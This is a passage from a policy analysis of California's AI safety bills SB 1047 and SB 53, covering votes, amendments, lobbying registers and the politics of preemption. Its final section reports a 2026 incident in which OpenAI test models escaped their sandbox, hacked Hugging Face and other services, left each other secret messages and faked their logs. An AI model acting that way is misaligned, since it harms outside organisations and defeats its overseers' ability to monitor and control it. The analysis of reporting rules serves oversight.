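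| SB 1047, Assembly, August 2024 | 48–16 | 62 and 17 | 46 Democrats and two Republicans voted Yes; at least one Democrat voted No |
| SB 1047, Senate, August 2024 | 30–9 | 31 and 9 | Consistent with a party-line vote |
| SB 53, Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | 30 and 10 | At least seven Republicans voted Yes |
| SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 60 and 20 | Most Republicans did not vote No |
| SB 53, Senate, September 2025 | 29–8 | 30 and 10 | Consistent with a nearly party-line vote |

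About three quarters of the Assembly's Democrats voted for SB 1047, less than two weeks after Pelosi's statement. The other sixteen voted No or did not vote, and Pelosi may have influenced some of them. In the Senate, support fell by only two votes between May and August, and one senator left the Democratic Party during that time. So the letters from Congress seem to have changed few votes there.

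The growing opposition to SB 1047 in the Senate came mainly from Republicans, who had little reason to follow Pelosi. But two Republicans voted for the bill in the Assembly. One of them, Devon Mathis, told his colleagues before the vote that "you have to put guardrails" on AI developers. SB 53 attracted more Republican support, at least before Wiener added the transparency rules.

State Democrats may have been more willing to act because they had the votes to pass a bill, while House Democrats would have needed Republican help. Wiener also chaired the state Senate's budget committee, and legislators have reasons to stay on good terms with its chair.

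### Preemption without a federal law

Lofgren and Eshoo wanted California to defer to federal legislation. In 2025, by contrast, Republicans in Washington proposed blocking state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place.

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and children's safety groups objected. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas championed the clause, but his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn moved to delete it. Her state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law to protect musicians' voices from AI copying. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

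Every House Democrat who voted on the tax bill opposed it, including the members still in office who had asked Newsom for a veto. Eshoo and Cárdenas had retired by then. The vote is weak evidence of Democrats' views on AI, because the bill also cut Medicaid, and they would have opposed it without the AI clause.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked his advisers to propose a federal law.

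An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made this argument against every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 remains in force, though the administration can still sue a state, and the threat of losing money might discourage legislators from passing new laws.

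In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a compromise draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also turn existing federal programmes into law.

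Unlike the 2025 clause, the draft included federal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 53 requires no audits, and SB 1047 would have required one a year. But the draft's three-year freeze on state AI development laws would probably have covered SB 53, preventing California from strengthening it during that time.

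The draft was much closer to what Lofgren and Eshoo had argued for in 2024, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. Unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Many Democrats who want federal rules evidently do not want them if that means giving up state laws. The 2024 argument that states should hold back because Congress was about to act had become harder to make after two years without action.

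### Congress after the 2026 hack

The July 2026 hack by OpenAI's models made AI safety a more urgent subject in Washington. Within days, members of the House unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The House bill went further than the shutdown rule Lofgren had opposed, which would only have required developers to be able to shut down their own models.

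Khanna's public position has moved furthest. In 2024 he signed the letter against SB 1047, which did not ban any line of research, and said the bill would punish entrepreneurs. By September 2026 he was planning the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

Khanna has arguably been consistent in preferring federal rules, since his new bill is federal. But the eight members had also objected that the danger was speculative and that strict rules would damage innovation, and both objections would apply even more strongly to a ban on self-improving AI. Khanna's view of the risk most likely changed because AI had become much more capable and alarming by 2026. We can't infer from his change what the other seven now think of their letter.

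Some Republicans have also moved toward federal AI safety rules. In September 2026 Cruz, the main Senate supporter of the 2025 moratorium, was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with fellow Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Semafor's sources said the resignation of an Anthropic researcher was a large part of the motivation.

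Democrats won the House in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### Wiener's race for Pelosi's seat

Wiener entered the race for Pelosi's seat in October 2025, about three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Pelosi, who was retiring after nearly four decades in the House, endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, over Wiener in May 2026. Pelosi's daughter was not his opponent in November. The endorsement is poor evidence of Pelosi's motives in August 2024, especially since she and Wiener had publicly disagreed about his best-known bill in between.

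AI money played a large part in the campaign. In mid-October, Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the pro-regulation network that Anthropic helps to fund, reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). His own campaign had raised $5.7 million, more than twice Chan's total, according to *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, a hostile account from The Phoenix Project, a local advocacy group. If that is right, Chan had raised less than $2.9 million in total, which is less than that single gift.

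Wiener's campaign also shared staff, a pollster, a fundraising consultant and a headquarters with a super PAC called Families for an Affordable San Francisco, according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrat Is Pushing the Limits of Super PAC Coordination* (2026). Super PACs normally keep their distance from candidates, and the report described this arrangement as pushing "legal extremes", which does not necessarily mean it was illegal.

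Opponents criticised Wiener for accepting help from a group with so much Anthropic money. He replied that he had earned the group's support by writing and passing AI rules before any other American legislator (Newsroom America, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*, 2026). That plausibly explains the group's choice, but he might still feel indebted to the company. His proposals since the election are more reassuring. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reports that he wants to block AI systems from improving themselves until there are strong safeguards, if ever, and to cap the computing power that companies use for research and training. Either rule would restrict Anthropic's main business about as much as its rivals'.

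Chan conceded on 4 November, the day after the election. Lopez (2026) reported in *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* that Wiener was leading by 55.5% to 44.5% with an estimated 57% of votes counted, and that Chan expected the gap to narrow. CBS News projected Wiener's victory in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*.

The result was hardly a referendum on his AI bills, because Chan also wanted to rein in AI and the two disagreed mainly about how, according to *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026). Her concession statement was about affordability, immigrant rights and workers, and Wiener's victory statement was about housing, health care and transit. But writing SB 1047 evidently did not ruin his career, and legislators in other states may have noticed that after the attacks on Alex Bores in New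 York.

Wiener now has to decide how far a federal law should override state laws like those he used to write. In 2024 he said he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted SB 1047, though he predicted "an uphill fight" to pass one. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he opposed broad preemption because states serve as laboratories for policy. These positions are compatible if he would give up state rules only for stronger federal ones. He has called for audits, a kill switch, whistleblower protections and a powerful federal regulator, citing legislation by Khanna as a model for the regulator.

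Wiener wants Congress to act within the first 100 days of the new session, and hopes for a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. He will arrive as a freshman, with no guarantee of influence over the subject he is known for (Pho, 2026, *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*). He said he was only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress, given its record on technology.

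## From the veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. In between, a group of experts he had convened wrote a report on frontier models, Wiener turned much of it into a bill, and the governor's staff helped negotiate the final text. Business associations still opposed the new bill, but fewer did, and several had softened their position.

### Pressure and polls

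By September 2024 Newsom had heard from unions and actors who wanted him to sign SB 1047, and from investors and members of Congress who opposed it. As the bill headed to his desk, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, all critics of the bill, had registered lobbyists working on it. Registrations show that a company paid someone to lobby, but not what the lobbyist said or whether the governor listened. The supporters' campaign is easier to follow because they wanted publicity. Nobody outside Newsom's office can say with much confidence which side influenced him more.

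Both sides claimed to have the public behind them. After a floor vote, Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said in a press release from Wiener's office that the "vast majority of Californians support this bill". The sponsors put support at 77%, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce reportedly found 28% in favour and 46% against.

A random sample of a thousand people usually has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a gap of 49 points cannot be due to chance and probably comes from the wording. Before asking for an opinion, the Chamber's pollsters reportedly told people that the bill would create a new state agency, could cost startups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might drive companies out of California. The warning about fines was misleading, since very few startups would have trained a covered model.

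The poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on is more useful. It found 62% in favour and 25% against, or about 71% in favour excluding the undecided. So a majority of Californians would probably have backed the bill after hearing a fair description. But most respondents were presumably learning about the bill from the pollster, so all these polls measured reactions to a short summary. They do not show how many voters would have held a veto against Newsom, which a governor has more reason to care about.

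### Newsom's reasons, tested against the bill

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He also rejected the main argument of Lofgren, Pelosi and OpenAI, who wanted states to leave the subject to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted much of the message in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53.

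Newsom's best-known objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He was right about the coverage, since the bill would not have applied to a dangerous new model that cost $50 million to train. But this is an odd reason for a veto, because the veto left the large models without the bill's safety rules as well. SB 53 does not solve the problem either, as it uses the same computation threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue.

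Newsom also complained that SB 1047 took no account of how people used a model, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whether or not a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint that June, telling the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill regulated the technology instead of "its high-risk applications". The duties did not depend on the use, but they were about preventing critical harm, and a developer would not have needed a new safety plan for every function. The same model can summarise one customer's emails and help another design a weapon. SB 53 doesn't distinguish between uses either.

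Newsom's remaining objections were that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and that rules needed to keep pace with the technology. The first was his strongest point. Lofgren and Anthropic had both warned that nobody yet knew how to write good safety standards, and Newsom noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing its guidance.

The second half is less convincing, because the law Newsom signed is in one respect less adaptable than the bill he vetoed. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, according to the summary in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature has to pass another law to adopt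 them.

Most of the published reasons therefore apply to SB 53 about as well as to SB 1047. The bills differ far more in what they demand of companies, since SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Newsom mentioned the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public, and this concern probably explains his two decisions better than his point about small models. He may also have found it easier to sign a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

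### The working group

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. He asked it for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which was almost exactly what he had said SB 1047 lacked. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of UC Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society.

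Although Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, the group's final report was quite friendly to regulation. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version on 17 June. It did not endorse any bill, but it recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

The group wrote that the evidence of danger had grown since its March draft. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that a version released within months might significantly help attackers. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Both statements came from the companies' own safety documents, which were voluntary disclosures of the kind that SB 53 would later require. They were not independent evidence, and sceptics sometimes suspect developers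 of advertising a model's power by warning about it. Still, the warnings were more specific than anything Newsom cited in his veto message.

The group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Wiener adopted this idea fairly directly in SB 53, which excludes harm from information a model provides if very similar information is already publicly available.

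The group used two historical comparisons to support its case for disclosure. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and energy companies had run simulations that predicted multiple future harms. The public would have benefited from seeing both industries' research. But these companies had already found the danger, and publication is much less useful if a developer has not looked for one. The group seems to have recognised this, because it wrote that developers alone were "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". It also wanted outside evaluators, both for their independence and because thousands of people with varied backgrounds would notice problems that a company's own staff had missed.

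It also recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It pointed out that many existing whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may be doing something dangerous but legal.

The group was more doubtful about thresholds. It thought training computation might work best as an easy first filter, to identify developers to examine more closely. It warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms could build risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Such thresholds might also catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

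### How the bill changed in 2025

For its first six months, SB 53 contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was adding transparency and incident reporting rules. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he called the bill "a work in progress". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection tightened the bill a week later, and amendments of 5 September loosened it.

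| | Wiener's text, 8 July | With the committee's changes, 16 July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full duties | All above 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $100 million | Those with revenue above $500 million; lighter duties for the rest |
| Third-party audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | From $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million |
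| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | Over 100 | Over 50 | Over 50 |
| Theft of a model's parameters | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| A model reaching its developer's own danger threshold for the first time | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
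| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Power to change which developers are covered | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

The committee's staff argued strongly for audits in July. They wrote that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without oversight, any more than a teacher would let students grade their own exams. They chose 2030 to give the auditing industry four years to grow, because commenters on the working group's draft had complained that the industry was immature and had no agreed standards.

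The staff took the $100 million revenue threshold from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. They presented it as an answer to the working group's doubts about relying on computation alone, even though the group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. The September amendments moved further from that advice by raising the threshold to $500 million, although they also gave smaller frontier developers some basic duties.

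The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million maximum in the July version applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. A developer that unknowingly published a document late, without endangering anyone, faced a maximum of $10,000. If it was a first violation, the developer could avoid the penalty by correcting the mistake within 30 days.

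The September text replaced all this with a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount to depend on severity. This was more lenient towards the worst offenders but harsher, at least on paper, towards careless ones. The maximum for a harmless mistake rose a hundredfold and the grace period disappeared, though a court is unlikely to impose anything close to $1 million for a late document.

The narrower incident categories could matter more in practice. Suppose a developer's tests show for the first time that its newest model has passed the company's own threshold for helping to make biological weapons. The July version would have given the developer 15 days to tell the Attorney General. Under the final law, this result alone is not a critical safety incident. A large developer would have to summarise its findings when it released the model, and if it used the model internally, it would send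 the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from that use. The state would still get some information, but perhaps months later.

The September text removed contractors, including some of the people best placed to notice problems, from the whistleblower protections. The committee pointed out that the bill would no longer protect outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The change went further than the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had requested in July. They had objected to calling contractors "employees", which they feared would cause legal confusion later, and had suggested the term "covered person" for both groups. It isn't clear who asked for contractors to be removed.

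The amendments also moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services, possibly in part because of cost. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, had estimated that its work under the bill would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, which it said it could not absorb, according to the Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis.

At SB 53's last committee hearing, on 11 September, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the September changes resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and with "stakeholders" (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Newsom's staff had therefore helped settle the text before it reached him, which is probably the main reason he signed it. There is no sign of a similar agreement over SB 1047.

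In exchange, the bill lost its audit requirement, the "verify" half of "trust but verify". The final version follows the working group's recommendations on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but large developers only have to describe how they use outside evaluators, if they use any. Some safety advocates were disappointed, as they had been when Wiener weakened SB 1047. The committee, which had called audits essential in July, passed the bill without them by 12 votes to 1.

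### The registers compared

The table counts the organisations in four official lists of supporters and opponents. It counts Encode once in each list, although the Assembly's two 2025 lists give it three lines. Without that correction, those two lists would total 40 and 56 supporters.

| Position | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025, Assembly list | SB 53, September 2025, Senate list |
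|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 39 | 38 | 54 | 48 |
| Support if amended | 2 | 0 | 0 | No separate category |
| Oppose unless amended | 2 | 4 | 4 | No separate category |
| Oppose | 19 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The two September lists differ even though staff compiled them within days of each other. The Senate list omits Anthropic and the Chamber of Progress, both of which sent representatives to the hearing on 11 September. It includes the California Democratic Party, the Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, none of which is on the Assembly list. Together, the lists name 60 supporters and nine opponents.

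The June 2024 list was not the last for SB 1047 either. BillSponsor's history shows further staff analyses on 5, 21, 23 and 28 August 2024. Such analyses normally include a list of supporters and opponents, and several well-known groups took sides after June, so the 2024 column probably understates the final totals. The comparison is more useful for tracking particular organisations than for measuring how much support grew.

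Wiener had to rebuild much of his coalition between the two bills. Of the 39 groups listed as supporting SB 1047 in June 2024, only ten reappear on the Assembly's September 2025 list of SB 53 supporters, counting Economic Security's national and Californian affiliates as one. The ten include SEIU California, Redwood Research and the startup Elicit. Lionheart Ventures, Mythos Ventures and most of the small technology companies were no longer listed, while parents' groups and more AI safety organisations had joined.

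The opponents changed much less. All nine opponents of SB 53 had opposed SB 1047, outright or unless amended. The other twelve opponents from June 2024 were no longer listed.

| Association | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
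| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
| Insights Association | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Not listed | Oppose |
| Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | Not listed | Oppose |
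| Business Software Alliance | Oppose unless amended | Not listed | Oppose |

Four associations softened their positions, and one, the Business Software Alliance, hardened its position. The Alliance's shift is puzzling because SB 53 was the milder bill. The Assembly committee didn't quote the Alliance's letter or explain its reasons, and it called the group the "Business Software Association". The committee may also have recorded the group's position incorrectly. The Senate list doesn't show whether it did, because it puts all opponents in one category.

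### Why some associations softened

The July register shows that the California Chamber of Commerce and the three other associations had already moved to "oppose unless amended" by the hearing on 16 July, so the September concessions can't explain that move. In July the bill still protected contractors, let the Attorney General decide which developers it covered, and had no revenue threshold. Wiener later gave way on all three points, but none of the four associations dropped its opposition.

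The number of outright opponents rose from two to five between July and September, although the bill was getting weaker. Wiener had added the transparency rules only a week before the July hearing, so the three new opponents may not have written their letters in time. The increase therefore doesn't show that the amendments provoked opposition.

The concessions may still have softened opposition in ways that the register does not record well. At the September hearing, the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. He replied that he couldn't speak for them. The platforms may have been satisfied, or may have preferred to let their trade associations object for them. Those associations were polite. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce promised to be "very brief" and thanked Wiener for his work, though the limit of two minutes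 per witness was also a reason to be brief.

The Chamber and its allies most likely softened in July because SB 53 replaced most of SB 1047's safety duties with disclosure. Their letter that month was warmer than anything they had written about SB 1047. They said that they "greatly appreciate" the new bill's different approach and that they expected amendments could resolve their concerns.

The working group's authority probably helped too. The associations accepted its report as the standard and argued that Wiener had departed from it, quoting it on marginal risk, company size and the danger of disclosing too much. This was sensible, since they would eventually have to persuade the governor, who had commissioned the report. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one because the report also shaped the bill. But the report's authority did not stop the Chamber of Progress and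 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group from opposing SB 53 outright.

Another theory is that opponents stopped worrying about California legislation because they hoped Congress would override state laws. This fits the trade associations poorly, because their softer position appeared only two weeks after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July against blocking state AI laws. That defeat should have made them fight harder in California. The parts of their letters that the committee printed also do not ask for federal preemption.

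The theory fits Andreessen Horowitz better, since its founders were putting money into a national political campaign by August. But the firm's absence from the SB 53 register is not evidence of a change, because it was also absent from the June 2024 register for SB 1047.

### What the associations still disliked

The Chamber of Progress made the broadest objections to SB 53, in a letter the committee printed in July. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that developers might face investigation over what a model could do rather than what it had done. It also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was not in the bill at that point. The threshold in Wiener's text was based on the number of computing operations, and the one in the committee's amendment was based on the company's revenue, so the letter was probably directed partly at an earlier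 version.

In September the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet sent a more careful joint letter. They argued that the law should depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on its developer's revenue. The working group agreed, and DeepSeek was a good example of why. But a law based on danger needs a reliable way to measure it, and the lack of one had been among the best objections to SB 1047. Applying the full rules to small developers would also have burdened the startups that business groups had spent 2024 defending. The Department of Technology can recommend definitions based on a model's capabilities, which seems a reasonable way to postpone the problem.

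The three associations also wanted the bill to say that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated people had substantially modified. Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger retrains it, and the stranger's version escapes control and injures someone. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving their own frontier models, but it does not clearly say whether the stranger's version still counts as the company's. The company would have 15 days to report the incident after discovering it, so it would not be at fault for failing to report an incident it never heard about. The request was still fair, and adding a sentence or two to the bill could have met it.

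The associations' complaints about secrecy had more merit in July than in September. In July they compared publishing details of a developer's cybersecurity to a bank posting the location of its cameras and its guards' routines online. The September text no longer required "specific detail", and it kept reports on internal models confidential. The associations then worried that hackers might steal those reports from the Office of Emergency Services. That could happen, but the reports are only summaries, and a thief would gain far more by stealing the model itself. The associations also called reporting every three months unnecessary, though the bill lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

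The associations argued that California law already protected whistleblowers well enough and that one industry should not have special rules. SB 53 itself somewhat strengthens this argument, because once breaking a published safety framework is illegal, an employee who reports it has some protection under ordinary labour law. The special rules mainly help an employee who reports a serious danger when the company has broken no law, perhaps because its framework was too lax to forbid what it did. The working group had identified much the same gap. The associations replied that "specific and substantial danger" was subjective and that researchers often disagree about risk. This is true, but the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

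They also asked for more flexible incident deadlines, because a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The September text mostly deals with this by letting developers amend their reports later.

They had a better case on penalties. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The July version had offered 30 days for minor first violations, and Wiener could have kept that grace period without weakening the rules on serious ones.

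## The 2026 hacking incident and the limits of the compromise

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open models that had criticised SB 1047 two years earlier. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but the state said the law did not require OpenAI to report the hack. By mid-September, Newsom was asking officials how to bring back the audits and shutdown controls in SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

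### The hack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside investigators and told law enforcement.

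Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced, and the models had gone looking for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the test called for hacking, but nobody had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

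The models took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by two Assembly committees. The known damage was modest by comparison. The models also got into accounts on four other online services. OpenAI deactivated the prototype.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed incidents too. In late August two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the OpenAI hack. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and that around 700 of them had joined the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation.

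### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares the final definitions with those in Wiener's text of 8 July 2025 and is based on the two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

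| Kind of incident | July 2025 text | Final law | The 2026 hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changing or stealing them | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Far below either line |
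| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The hack resembled the events SB 53 was written to address, since the law lists a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could occur. But the hack was far below the required scale.

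The 2025 amendments mattered most for the third kind of incident, loss of control. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense. The July 2025 text would have required it to report this if the result was damage to "rights in money or property". Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and pay for an investigation, which would probably have been enough. By 5 September 2025 an amendment had removed the words about money and property, so financial harm no longer counted. The committee described the change as limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", which is a little misleading here, because loss of control already had to cause harm.

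Critics had focused on a different change. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model's parameters should be "a huge, huge red flag" even before anyone is hurt. Her criticism of SB 53 is sensible but isn't relevant to this hack.

The fourth kind is harder to dismiss than the state's answer suggests. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack, so KQED was wrong to report that the law expressly excludes this sort of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought that the exclusion arguably did not apply. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs, which became public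 after Snow had spoken, are strong evidence that they had.

The remaining condition, added by another of the September 2025 amendments, is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to meet, since a hack with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. But OpenAI itself said the incident implied that hacking abilities once thought theoretical also worked in the real world. The state's position was reasonable on 10 August and looks weaker now, though a company that preferred not to report could still defend its choice.

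The background paper for the hearing left out the fourth kind of incident and described the law as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. If legislators and officials generally read SB 53 that way, the deception rule may have little effect even when it applies.

Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a company has to report an incident only after establishing that it reveals a greater danger, but officials need the report to judge the danger. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. So the laws that OpenAI had backed in those states, although stronger in other respects, would not clearly have required a report either.

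A compulsory report under SB 53 would also have needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The report would have been exempt from the state's public records law. OpenAI's blog post gave the public much more information. These limits matter more when a company stays silent. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

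### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed "this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", because there were several ways to trigger the bill.

SB 1047's reporting rule covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The final text listed several types, including a covered model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. The category of control failures describes the OpenAI hack well.

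A company could still have argued about the word "demonstrably", since the bill was concerned with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. So SB 1047 had a requirement similar to the one in SB 53's deception rule, but with fewer other conditions. Wiener is probably right if the models exceeded the bill's cost and computation thresholds, but he is more confident than the wording justifies.

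Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, did not dispute his reading. She replied that the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations about which models and companies the law covers, but not about what counts as a critical safety incident. The legislature can amend SB 53 at any time, as it can any law.

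Other supporters of SB 1047 made a broader claim. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and more precautions against losing control of models. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have "sped up state AI policy by about two years". The first audit might not have taken place before the July hack, since the bill required one a year from 2026. But audits might have answered questions that are still open. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

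The shutdown rule would probably have made less difference, because OpenAI was able to turn its models off once it knew what they were doing. It had trouble noticing. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. By September, he was saying that the critics of SB 1047 had been wrong. That was a better message for his congressional campaign, though the two views are compatible.

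### SB 53's first year

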